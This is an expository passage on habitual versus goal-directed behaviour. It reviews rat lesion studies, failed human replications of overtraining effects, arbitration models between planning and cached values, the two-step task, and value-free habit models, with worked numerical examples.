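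Rats with lesions in the dorsomedial striatum become habitual at a stage of training when healthy rats still respond to devaluation, whereas rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum remain goal-directed even after extended training. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments that found a similar contrast between two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain. After both limited and extended training, rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex were insensitive to devaluation, while rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex were sensitive to it. Prelimbic lesions also abolished sensitivity to contingency degradation, which suggests that the two behavioural tests have something in common.

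After extended training, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum or infralimbic cortex adjust when a food is devalued, while healthy rats with the same training do not. General impairment could explain why other lesions make rats less flexible, but it can't explain this result. The damage can hardly have given the rats knowledge of what the lever produces, so they must have learned it in the ordinary way and kept it throughout training. Healthy overtrained rats may well keep that knowledge too, but fail to use it.

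This is good evidence that more than one process controls lever pressing, but weaker evidence for two self-contained systems that take turns. Dolan and Dayan think it likely that in an intact animal both kinds of control operate at once and compete. They also report that prelimbic lesions disrupt goal-directed behaviour if made before training but not if made afterwards. The prelimbic cortex therefore seems necessary for learning what an action leads to, but not for acting on that knowledge later. The anatomical evidence for two separate circuits is also incomplete. The prelimbic cortex connects with the dorsomedial striatum, as one would expect of two parts of a goal-directed circuit, but no one has found a direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum.

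Recordings from healthy brains also complicate the idea that control passes from one region to the other. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) state their findings in their title, *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*. On the simplest two-system account, the regions should remain distinct as the habit takes over. The dorsolateral striatum also contributes to sequences of movement such as grooming, and to skills such as balancing on a turning rod, so a lesion there may affect more than habit. A lesion also cannot show whether the missing tissue stored cached values or only connections between situations and responses.

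### Three days of training in people

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty adapted the rat experiment for people in 2009. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for snacks. One abstract image signalled that one key could earn M&Ms, and another signalled that a different key could earn Fritos. They could press as often as they liked, and a snack became available about every ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Afterwards, each person ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing, then went back to the task, which no longer delivered snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen, a region that researchers take to correspond to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, increased with training.

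For almost a decade this was the only published experiment to show that longer training makes people more habitual. De Wit and colleagues then reported five failures to find the effect. The failures came from two research groups that had been struggling separately and decided to publish together when they learned of each other's work.

In the first experiment, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group of 36 had two practice trials with each signal, and another group of 38 had 33. The experimenters then unplugged the electrode on one wrist in full view of the participant, which made it pointless to press the pedal that protected that wrist. The second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks, with three groups of 24, and the third used points, with 43 people. In all three experiments, longer training did not make people more likely to keep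 making responses that no longer had any benefit.

The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's, but outside the scanner. In one, 33 people trained for one day and 31 for three days. In the other, 24 people trained for one day and pressed about 2,100 times on average, while 27 trained for three days and pressed about 11,400 times. But both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten, and by a similar amount. De Wit and colleagues calculated that the results were nearly four times as probable if the length of training made no difference to this drop as if it did. That is moderate evidence, and they acknowledge that more training might still have produced habits.

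They also noticed a small difference in procedure. Their participants were told at the start of every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks. Tricomi's participants were told this only on the first day, so the one-day group heard it shortly before the test and the three-day group heard it two days before. The original difference between the groups might have come from how recently they had heard the instruction.

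Two larger studies followed, and Tricomi co-wrote both. Pool and colleagues repeated her experiment in four laboratories, with more than 300 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. The devaluation lowered people's liking for the snack at every site, and people pressed less for it, but the length of training had no significant effect at any site. Pool and colleagues then combined their results with those of Tricomi and de Wit. The standardised effect of devaluation on pressing was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. This difference is in the direction Tricomi found, but it could easily have arisen by chance.

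Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, thought that these repetitions might have failed because they took place outside a scanner. A scanner is noisy, cramped and strange, so it might stress people or take up some of the attention they need for goal-directed control. After a journal had accepted their plan, they ran the task inside a scanner with 123 people, 61 trained for one day and 62 for three (group sizes from the study's public data record, 2022). Longer training again made no difference, and they could not link changes in the putamen to how habitual an individual was.

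| Study | One day | Three days | Setting | More habit after longer training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Scanner | Yes |
| De Wit and colleagues, first copy | 33 | 31 | Laboratory | No |
| De Wit and colleagues, second copy | 24 | 27 | Laboratory | No |
| Pool and colleagues | Over 300 in both groups together | | Four laboratories | No |
| Gera and colleagues | 61 | 62 | Scanner | No |

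The original experiment was the smallest of these, and the simplest explanation is that its result was due to chance. That would still leave open whether people formed habits in the task, because the groups would have behaved alike if both groups or neither had formed them.

### Did one day already produce habits?

Pool and colleagues considered this possibility after looking at individual participants. For each person, they calculated how much pressing changed for the snack that was still wanted, and subtracted the change for the unwanted one. A large positive score means the person cut back mainly on the unwanted snack, and a score near zero means devaluation made little difference. The scores fitted two groups of people better than one, and most participants in both training conditions belonged to the group with scores near zero. The average had suggested goal-directed control because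 a minority had cut back a great deal. Gera and colleagues found the same in their data.

On this view, one day of the task is enough to produce habits in most people, so two more days of training can add little. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Pool and colleagues also found that participants with more anxiety and chronic worry tended to act out of habit after one day, while calmer participants did so only with further training.

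In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) think that most of these people were not acting from habit. They suspect that the participants still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat what they earned during the test, and someone who is full of M&Ms may still want some for later. Hogarth and Chase found something similar with smokers, who kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill because they knew the craving would return. Other participants may press out of boredom or because they think the experimenter expects it. Some may say they are full only because they are embarrassed or want to go home. In the first of de Wit's two attempts to replicate the experiment, participants ate about 40 grams on average at the eating stage, but at least one ate only about 2 grams.

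Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020) raise similar worries in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* about asking people to eat large amounts of junk food in a laboratory. An average fall in liking does not remove the problem, because some people's liking may hardly have fallen. Eating one snack can also put people off the other, and they will then press about equally for both even if they have no habit.

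Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tried to avoid these difficulties by using money. Participants earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. After training, they read that because of a crisis, one of the two would now lose them money. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 students, who had not learned which image went with which reward, leaving 55 who had trained for one day and 52 who had trained for three. Longer training had no significant effect on how people responded to the change in value, though the statistical evidence for no effect was weak. When the researchers sorted participants by the score that Pool and colleagues used, 71 fell into the more sensitive group and 36 into the less sensitive one. Most of those 36 had still cut back somewhat on the reward that now cost them money.

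Fewer people appeared habitual after three days of training (12 of 52) than after one day (24 of 55). If one day had already pushed habits to their maximum, we would expect at least as many after three days. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the people with more training understood the task better and were less confused by the new instructions.

They also compared the scores with how much people said they liked each reward. People who still found the devalued reward pleasant were less likely to cut back on it. In their reanalysis of the data from Pool and from Gera, people whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen least, compared with the other snack, also changed their pressing least. These relationships were modest, with correlations of 0.32 in their own data, 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between people.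 A single rating is a rough measure of wanting, so the true relationship may be stronger, but the data do not show that incomplete devaluation explains every case.

The score can also mislead. Suppose one person presses three times a second for each reward during training. In the test, she keeps that rate for the reward she still wants and drops to 1.5 for the devalued one, which gives her a score of 1.5. A second person presses only 0.2 times a second for each reward in training, then keeps that rate for the wanted reward and stops pressing for the devalued one. His score of 0.2 puts him nearer the habitual end, although he did what a goal-directed person should do. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the method had classed some people in their data as insensitive to the devalued reward's value even though they never pressed for it in the test.

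Vázquez-Millán and colleagues make a strong case that researchers shouldn't take persistent pressing as proof of a habit, but it is harder to show that the participants had no habits. A snack someone is tired of is merely unattractive, while a gold bar that costs them money gives them a positive reason to hold back. The switch to money may therefore have both removed any wish for the outcome and given people more reason to suppress a habit if they had one. The researchers say that they can't know whether people form habits in Tricomi's task, and that an unhurried test would allow people to override them. They also had no comparison group that used food, so we can't tell how much of the difference from earlier studies was due to better devaluation.

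Ceceli and colleagues found some evidence that money can suppress a habit. They used the associations people already have between green and going and between red and stopping. Fifty students saw coloured lights and had to press a key for one colour and do nothing for the other. The half who saw red and green held back less accurately when green meant stop than when red did. For the other half, who saw blue and purple, it made no difference which colour meant stop. In a later experiment, feedback on performance did not remove the difficulty with red and green, but feedback combined with a payment did. If a modest payment can overcome an association that people have practised since childhood, the threat of losing money could presumably overcome one that is three days old.

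### Habits under time pressure

If people suppress their habits when they have time to think, an experimenter might reveal those habits by limiting that time. In a forced-response task, participants must respond at a fixed moment, and the experimenter varies how long before that moment the stimulus appears, so that preparation time ranges from ample to almost none.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) used this method in an experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. Participants learned which of four responses to make to each of four stimuli, either in a single session or over four days. The correct responses to two of the stimuli then changed. When participants had very little time to prepare, those with four days of practice made the old response by mistake more often than those with one session, but when they had more time, the amount of practice made no difference.

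Practice seems to have left these people with a response that was ready before they worked out the correct one. With a little more time, they could replace it, so an experimenter who measured only unhurried responses would have found no sign of a habit. Two related studies found traces of this conflict in correct responses too. Martínez-López and colleagues found that people with more training took longer to produce the new, correct response. Luque and colleagues found that people were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value, and that this delay grew with training, though they could detect it only under time pressure.

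*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that people made more habitual errors after longer training in a task that did not force them to respond at a set moment. The researchers looked for these errors among the responses that people happened to make quickly. They found the same effect in a simplified version of the task.

Time pressure alone may not be enough to reveal a habit. After their second copy of Tricomi's experiment, de Wit and colleagues gave the same people a speeded test, in which each image appeared for 0.8 seconds and participants were to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, they responded about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than three times for the other, and performance was no worse after three days of training than after one. Perhaps 0.8 seconds was long enough to think. It may also matter that these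 participants only had to refrain from pressing, whereas Hardwick's had to replace one response with another. Du and Haith (2025) found that choosing which response to prepare becomes habitual more readily than starting a movement does. If they are right, a test in which people only have to hold back will miss much of what practice has made automatic.

In Hardwick's experiment, the experimenters changed which response was correct, but participants wanted to be correct throughout, so it was not strictly a devaluation test. It shows that a practised response can persist when it no longer achieves what the person wants, but not that people will go on working for something they have stopped wanting.

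Short training remains a problem for all of these experiments. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that laboratory training usually takes place over a few short sessions in an unfamiliar place, while everyday habits take weeks or months to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Even the 15 people who trained for three days in Tricomi's experiment had far less time than that. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports another failure in which people had five times as many training trials as a comparison group, but all in a single session.

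One way round this is to study habits that people already have. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment with cinema-goers, some of whom had a strong habit of eating popcorn at films. The popcorn was stale, and therefore devalued. The strength of people's habit predicted how much of it they ate in the cinema but not in a meeting room. Because the researchers did not assign the habits, people with strong habits may have differed from the others in other ways, such as caring less about freshness. But caring less about freshness should also have led them to eat more stale popcorn in the meeting room.

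## When does an agent plan, and when does it use cached values?

The same person can plan one choice and rely on cached values for the next. Researchers use the term "arbitration" for the process that determines which method controls a given action. Some think it depends on which method gives the more reliable estimate, and others on whether planning would bring enough benefit to justify the time or effort it takes. Both views imply that practice should usually shift control towards cached values, but they differ on which other factors should affect control.

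### Using the less uncertain estimate

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain estimates the value of each action both by planning and from cached values, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and acts on the less uncertain one. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the action's true value. An agent that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time can't predict the result of the next press, but it isn't uncertain about the value of pressing.

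Both estimates start out uncertain, and some uncertainty always remains because the world may change. Planning makes better use of each experience, so the planned estimate improves sooner. But it is approximate, because the brain can't search every possibility. Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of the search adds some error, whereas looking up a cached value adds almost none.

Some invented numbers show why training should then favour cached values. Suppose a cached value's uncertainty is 3 divided by the number of relevant experiences. The planner's uncertainty is 1 divided by that number, plus 0.015 for each step it looks ahead. A rat has to press a lever and then put its nose into a food tray, so pressing is two steps from the food and entering the tray is one. The rat never has more than 100 relevant experiences, because older ones are out of date. If it divides its time between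 two levers, it has at most 50 for each.

| Action | Relevant experiences | Uncertainty, planned | Uncertainty, cached | Method used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | Planning |
| Lever, late in training | 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Cached value |
| Food tray, late in training | 100 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Planning |
| One of two levers, late in training | 50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Planning |

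Early in training, planning controls the rat's behaviour because it makes better use of scarce experience. Practice reduces that advantage but not the error in the planner's calculations, so cached values eventually control lever pressing. The rat continues to plan its visits to the tray because they take only one step of calculation. Adding a second lever keeps experience scarce, so planning continues to control lever pressing in that case.

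Daw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a full version of the model. This pattern matches experiments in which overtrained rats kept pressing for a devalued food when they had one action and one outcome, but not when they had two of each. The evidence about the food tray is weaker. In the experiment Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions. The theory was built to account for these results, so fitting them is only a modest test. The shift toward habit that it explains may also be less general than it once seemed, because extra training has repeatedly failed to make people more habitual in the snack experiments.

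The theory makes a riskier prediction about what psychologists call incentive learning, in which some actions become sensitive to devaluation only after the animal has tasted the devalued food. The usual explanation is that the animal has to taste the food to learn its new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting it makes the planner's estimates less uncertain, so that the planner controls the action in place of the cached value. If they are right, animals with lesions that disable the caching system should be sensitive to devaluation without tasting the devalued food.

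The theory also presents habit more favourably than the view that irrational impulses interfere with a rational planner. According to Daw and colleagues, "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends", and cached values sometimes serve those ends better than planning does.

### Planning when it is worth the wait

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an agent plans when it expects to gain more from planning than it would lose by waiting. They treat planning as accurate but slow. A rat earns no food while it plans, so they calculate the loss as the time planning takes multiplied by the reward the agent has recently been earning per unit of time.

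The gain from planning comes from the chance that it will change the agent's choice. Suppose a rat has a cached value of 9 for a lever and 6 for a chain. It has had little training, so the lever's true value is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 14. Knowing the true value would help only if it were 4, because the rat would then switch to the chain and gain 2. The probability of this is one in three, so the expected gain is about 0.67. If planning takes two seconds and the rat usually gets 0.2 units of reward per second, it gives up 0.4 by planning. This is less than the expected gain, so the rat should plan.

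After more training, the possible values of the lever narrow to 7, 9 and 11. The lever is now better than the chain whatever its exact value, so planning can gain nothing and the rat should rely on its cached values. But if the chain were also worth 9, it would again be useful to know whether the lever was worth 7, and the expected gain would return to 0.67. The rat should then go on planning even after long training. (In the full model, the range never narrows to a single value, because the agent gradually forgets old experience.)

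The two theories therefore give different reasons why rats with two levers stay goal-directed. On the uncertainty account, the rats have less experience of each lever, and the relative worth of the foods doesn't matter. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, rats stay goal-directed after long training only if the foods are about equally good. An experimenter could test this by overtraining rats on two levers, one earning a much better food, and then devaluing that food. If the rats kept pressing for it, the result would favour the model of Keramati and colleagues, who know of only one experiment in which both actions were available at the same time. That experiment used equally good foods.

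Their model also predicts how long decisions take, which the basic uncertainty rule does not. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, and they do this less with practice. People in a learning task responded more slowly while they were working out which responses earned rewards than once they knew. People also take longer to respond when they have more options, but this difference disappears with practice. The model reproduces all of these findings, except that it predicts response time rises linearly with the number of options, when it actually rises logarithmically.

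### The two-step task

A devaluation test examines an agent's behaviour at one moment, after one change. To follow the arbitration between planning and cached values as it happens, researchers needed a task that could distinguish the two on every trial. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task that most later studies use.

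Kool and colleagues describe a version with a story about space travel. The participant chooses between two spaceships. Spaceship A goes to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the purple planet 30 per cent of the time, while spaceship B does the reverse. On each planet, the participant chooses between two aliens, each of which may hand over treasure. The chance of treasure from each alien drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the participant has to keep learning.

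The informative trials are those on which a spaceship goes to its less likely planet. Suppose the participant takes spaceship A, lands on the purple planet, and gets treasure. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each planet has only one alien, treasure is worth 1, every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5.

A model-free learner credits the treasure to spaceship A and raises A's value from 0.5 to 0.75. Spaceship B's value stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again. This assumes that reward at the end of a trial directly updates the value of the first choice, which most models of the task allow to some degree.

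A planner raises the value of the purple planet to 0.75 and leaves the red planet at 0.5. It then works out the value of each spaceship from where it is likely to go:

- Spaceship A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Spaceship B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B because B is more likely to return it to the purple planet. The same calculation gives the following choices for the other kinds of trial.

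| What happened after taking spaceship A | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Likely planet, treasure | Takes A again | Takes A again |
| Likely planet, no treasure | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Unlikely planet, treasure | Takes A again | Switches to B |
| Unlikely planet, no treasure | Switches to B | Takes A again |

People's choices fall between these patterns. They are more likely to repeat a choice after treasure, as a model-free learner would be, but the effect of treasure also depends on whether the spaceship went to the likely planet. Researchers describe the mixture with a weight w between 0 and 1:

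Q = w × (planned value) + (1 − w) × (cached value)

If w is 0.5, the participant in the example values spaceship A at 0.6625 and B at 0.5875. She will probably take A again, but she prefers it much less strongly than a model-free learner does. She prefers B only if w is above about 0.71. The weight doesn't show how the mixture comes about. A person who blends two values on every trial may be hard to distinguish from one who plans on some trials and not on others.

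Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched the mixture in people's choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect only model-free prediction errors. This result makes it harder to treat the two methods as separate systems that interact only when one of them takes control.

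People rely more on cached values when something interferes with their thinking. In an experiment that Kool and colleagues describe, people who had to hold two numbers in memory during a trial relied strongly on cached values and showed almost no sign of planning. In another, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for deliberate control, and people again relied more on cached values. Planning therefore seems to draw on a limited mental capacity, leaving less of it for other tasks.

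### Do people plan more when it pays?

Kool and colleagues think that people weigh the extra reward from planning against the effort it takes. The original two-step task is a poor test of this because planning hardly increases reward there. The treasure is too unpredictable for a planner to estimate well what each alien is worth, and the choice of spaceship has little effect on the chance of treasure. Across 197 participants, the correlation between how much people planned and how much they earned was only 0.10, which could easily have been chance.

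They therefore designed a task in which planning does earn people more points. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one spaceship always goes to the red planet and the other always goes to the purple planet. An alien on each planet gives out points, and the number it gives drifts over time. After earning many points on the purple planet with a spaceship from the first pair, a planner knows to take the purple-bound spaceship from the second pair as well. A model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. Across 184 people, the correlation between how much they planned and how many points they earned was 0.55.

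The researchers then told participants at the start of some trials that points would be worth five times as much as usual. People planned more on these trials in the new task, but not in the original one. This suggests that they had learned something about whether planning was worthwhile in the task they were doing. If they had simply thought harder whenever more money was available, they would have planned more in both tasks.

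The uncertainty account can't explain the effect, because multiplying a reward by five doesn't make either estimate more accurate. Kool and colleagues say that the model of Keramati and colleagues can't readily explain it either, since it also relies on uncertainty about cached values. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because if an agent multiplied its cached values by five on a high-stakes trial, its expected gain from planning would also rise fivefold, while its average earnings would hardly change. But the model would then predict more planning in the original task too, because it assumes that planning always yields accurate values.

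Kool and colleagues also need to explain why people plan as much as they do in the original task if planning there takes effort and earns nothing extra. Perhaps people arrive with a general expectation that planning helps, and a single session is too short to correct it.

Any theory of this kind also faces a regress, because an agent saves no effort if it has to make a demanding calculation to find out whether a demanding calculation is worthwhile. Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of each method the way a model-free learner learns the value of an action, from the rewards it has brought and the effort it has required. On this view, the choice between planning and habit can itself depend on cached values.

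In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn when to plan without being told about the stakes. They gave 140 students the newer task. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair of spaceships as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time, so repeating a successful choice usually worked well. For the other group, the pair changed 80 per cent of the time, so it was more useful to apply what they had learned from one pair to the other. Both groups then did another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time.

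In this final phase, the average weight on planning was 0.79 in the group used to changes and 0.67 in the group used to repetition. This difference would be expected if people carry over a way of choosing that suited their earlier surroundings. But the evidence is mixed. A direct analysis of whether people repeated their choices found no reliable difference in strategy between the groups, so the result depends on the computational model that Held and colleagues fitted to the choices.

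### Does the task measure planning?

A model-free learner can produce the planner's pattern of choices if it has a richer description of its situation. For example, it might keep track of which planet has recently yielded more treasure, and store separate values for the spaceships in each case. When that is the purple planet, it has a higher cached value for spaceship B, because B has usually led to treasure at such times. After taking spaceship A to the purple planet and finding treasure there, it will switch to B without working out where either spaceship goes. Akam, Costa and Dayan examined this problem in 2015, and Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, acknowledge that it could affect their results. Such a learner needs a lot of practice to acquire these values, so the problem is more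 serious for animals trained over many sessions than for people who do a couple of hundred trials.

Planning can also be mistaken for the use of cached values. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who seem partly model-free may be planning with an inaccurate model of the task. For example, a participant might not realise that the spaceships' routes are fixed. When spaceship A takes her to the purple planet and she finds treasure, she concludes that A now goes to the purple planet, and takes it again. If she finds no treasure, she avoids A for the same reason. She makes exactly the choices a model-free learner would, although she is thinking about where the spaceships go. Feher da Silva and Hare reported that people who received more detailed instructions chose almost entirely like planners.

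Held and colleagues reply that the criticism doesn't undermine their findings, because an inaccurate model would also take effort to use, and people would still have to decide how much effort to make. This may be enough to defend the claim that people adjust their strategy to their surroundings, but it doesn't show that the lower-effort strategy uses cached values.

In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015), participants had to answer seven questions about the instructions correctly before starting, and their choices still showed a strong model-free influence. Gross misunderstanding of the instructions is therefore a less likely explanation, though someone could pass the test and still form odd beliefs about the task's spaceships later.

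Gillan and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether planning in the two-step task is related to habit as psychologists test for it. In their first experiment, 90 people played two versions of the task online, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. They then had ten more chances to play for each kind, without seeing the results. Each choice cost one cent, so a goal-directed person should have stopped playing for the worthless coins.

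People who had planned more during the 200 trials were more likely to stop. The degree to which their choices had been model-free made no detectable difference. The participants evidently understood which coins were worthless, because when they could collect coins freely for four seconds, they took an average of 5.4 valuable ones and 0.6 worthless ones.

People could have passed this test without using anything they had learned from their choices, because the colour of the screen's border showed which coins they were playing for. In a second experiment, Gillan and colleagues therefore gave 95 people a single game in which one planet paid gold and the other paid silver. To avoid the worthless coins, participants now had to choose the right first option. Planning again predicted sensitivity to devaluation, and model-free choice did not.

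The two experiments give good reason to think that the two-step task and the devaluation test measure something in common. They also suggest that people fail the devaluation test because they plan too little rather than because they have especially strong cached values. Gillan and colleagues rightly treat the lack of a link between devaluation performance and model-free choice with caution, because they didn't vary the length of training, and more practice might reveal one. The results are also correlations between people. The link between planning and passing the devaluation test remained after controlling for how well participants understood the instructions, but some other trait, such as willingness to make an effort, could lead a person both to plan and to stop playing for worthless coins.

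### Recordings from monkeys

If planning and cached values both influence choice, the brain should show signs of both during the same task. Miranda and colleagues recorded from 661 neurons in two rhesus monkeys performing a version of the two-step task with the usual 70 and 30 per cent transitions. The rewards changed every few trials. In simulations, a planner earned slightly more reward per trial (about 1.30 units) than a model-free learner (1.24), while an agent choosing at random earned 1.00. The monkeys' choices reflected both methods, but mostly planning.

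The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, showed the strongest signs of planning. About 30 per cent of the neurons recorded there tracked the planned value of an option but not its cached value, and another 18 per cent tracked both. In the other three regions, no more than 8 per cent tracked both. Miranda and colleagues suggest that the anterior cingulate may help arbitrate between planning and cached values because it has access to both kinds of value.

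They found another sign of planning in the caudate, part of the striatum. After a likely transition, activity there rose with the value of the option the monkey had chosen, but after an unlikely one, it rose with the value of the other option. This makes sense for an animal that knows the structure of the task, because an unlikely transition takes it where the other option usually leads. The caudate and the neighbouring putamen also carried signals that resembled the prediction errors of model-free learning. As in the human brain scans, the two kinds of signal occurred in the same places.

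Recordings of this kind can't show that a signal controls behaviour, as a reviewer pointed out. The reviewer also worried that heavy training before the recordings had affected how the monkeys chose. Miranda and colleagues replied that planning had remained dominant over weeks of testing, and that the task encouraged it. They explained that the monkeys knew the transitions so well that planning had become quick and easy, while frequent changes in reward made flexibility useful. Such persistent planning is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice alone produces habits. It fits better with theories of arbitration, in which practice favours cached values only if the environment is stable enough to keep them accurate.

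### When relying on a habit is reasonable

On these theories, relying on a habit can be reasonable even when the action it produces is a mistake. Suppose the person at the nursery door goes through a thousand doorways in the dark, and stopping to think about the light takes 1 unit of time and effort each time. Behind one of the doors is a sleeping baby, and if she turns on the light there, she loses the equivalent of 200 units. She loses 1,000 units in total if she always stops to think, but only 200 if she never does. Leaving the light to habit is therefore a reasonable policy, though turning it on at the nursery is still a mistake given what she wants. She would do better still if she could think only on unusual evenings, but noticing that an evening is unusual also takes some attention.

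Her values can help to explain why she leaves light switches to habit. She cares about seeing where she is going, and also about the other things she could do with her time and attention. This doesn't give her a reason to turn on the light tonight. The explanation also doesn't require her to have weighed up whether to deliberate, since on Kool and colleagues' view she may simply have learned that thinking about switches isn't worth the effort.

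The slip need not mean that arbitration has failed, either. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, the agent estimates the gain from planning using only its cached values and its uncertainty about them. After years of uneventful evenings, her cached value for flipping the switch is high and very certain, and the sleeping baby has not changed it. The estimated gain will therefore be too small to justify the wait, even though planning would be worthwhile this evening. Planning before arbitration would avoid this mistake, but it would lose much of the time saved by using cached values.

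This defence of habit holds only when the effort saved outweighs the harm risked. If waking the baby would be dangerous, and she knew it, a moment's thought at the door would be worth the effort. The stakes experiments suggest that people can respond to differences in how much is at stake when they notice them. A smoker who lights a cigarette without thinking also saves some effort, but the saving is tiny compared with the harm.

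## Do habits store values at all?

Most theories of arbitration assume that a person acting from habit consults a cached value. Many psychologists would deny this, because on the classic view of habit the situation triggers the response directly. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, which draws on health psychology, neuroscience and animal learning, defends the classic view. It accepts that people form habits by repeating actions that were often rewarded, but holds that the context then brings the response to mind independently of any goal.

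A model-free learner acts on stored values that rise after good results and fall after bad ones. Collingwood (2025) calls reward-based habits an oxymoron in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, an Oxford doctoral thesis.

Thorndike's law of effect falls between these views, because satisfaction strengthens a response without storing an estimate of how good it has been. Some reinforcement learning models are similar. One component, the critic, predicts reward, and its prediction errors adjust a second component, the actor, which stores only a tendency to act. A habit could therefore depend on reward to form without storing a value. The more radical proposal is that reward plays no direct part even in forming the habit.

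### Strengthening by repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which performing an action in a situation makes the agent more likely to perform it there again, whether or not reward follows. This revives Thorndike's law of exercise. A simple rule of this kind is

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[c − H(s,a)]

H(s,a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in situation s. The term c is 1 if the agent has just done a in s and 0 if it did something else. As before, α is the learning rate. The rule has the same form as the update for a cached value when a trial ends after one action, except that c replaces the reward.

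Suppose a rat presses a lever four times. The first two presses each earn a reward of 1, and the experimenter disconnects the feeder after that. The rat then pulls a chain three times and earns 1 each time. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2 and starts every quantity at zero.

| Trial | Action | Reward | Lever, cached value | Chain, cached value | Lever, habit strength | Chain, habit strength |
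|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lever | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | Lever | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | Lever | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 4 | Lever | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 5 | Chain | 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Chain | 1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 7 | Chain | 1 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The two learners agree as long as every press is rewarded. On the third trial, the lever's cached value falls while the habit of pressing it gets stronger. On the fifth, pulling the chain weakens the lever habit, because the rat did something else in the same situation, but leaves the lever's cached value unchanged. After six trials, the chain has the higher cached value, but the lever habit is still slightly stronger than the chain habit.

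A rat with only this rule would have had no reason to try the chain, and would have been no more likely to settle on a useful action than a useless one. The model therefore pairs the habit system with a goal-directed system that responds to reward. The habit system learns from everything the agent does, including actions the goal-directed system chose. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* in which action A earned reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials the probabilities swapped. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favouring A until long after the swap, when the agent had begun to choose B consistently.

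According to *Habits without values*, the model reproduces insensitivity to both outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, as well as the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. Overtraining strengthens its habits through repetition. The arbitration rule gives the goal-directed system more control when actions differ clearly in what they earn. Habit should therefore take over sooner on an interval schedule, where pressing faster earns little extra. The model also explains perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choices regardless of the results.

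Most of these findings don't favour the model over cached values, because cached values also make an agent insensitive to devaluation. A better test would let the animal go on earning the food it no longer wants. Each unwanted pellet should lower a cached value, but it should not weaken a value-free habit unless the animal does something else. In a healthy rat, the goal-directed system would also affect behaviour and obscure this difference. If a lesion had disabled that system, a purely value-free habit should persist more or less indefinitely, which seems implausible.

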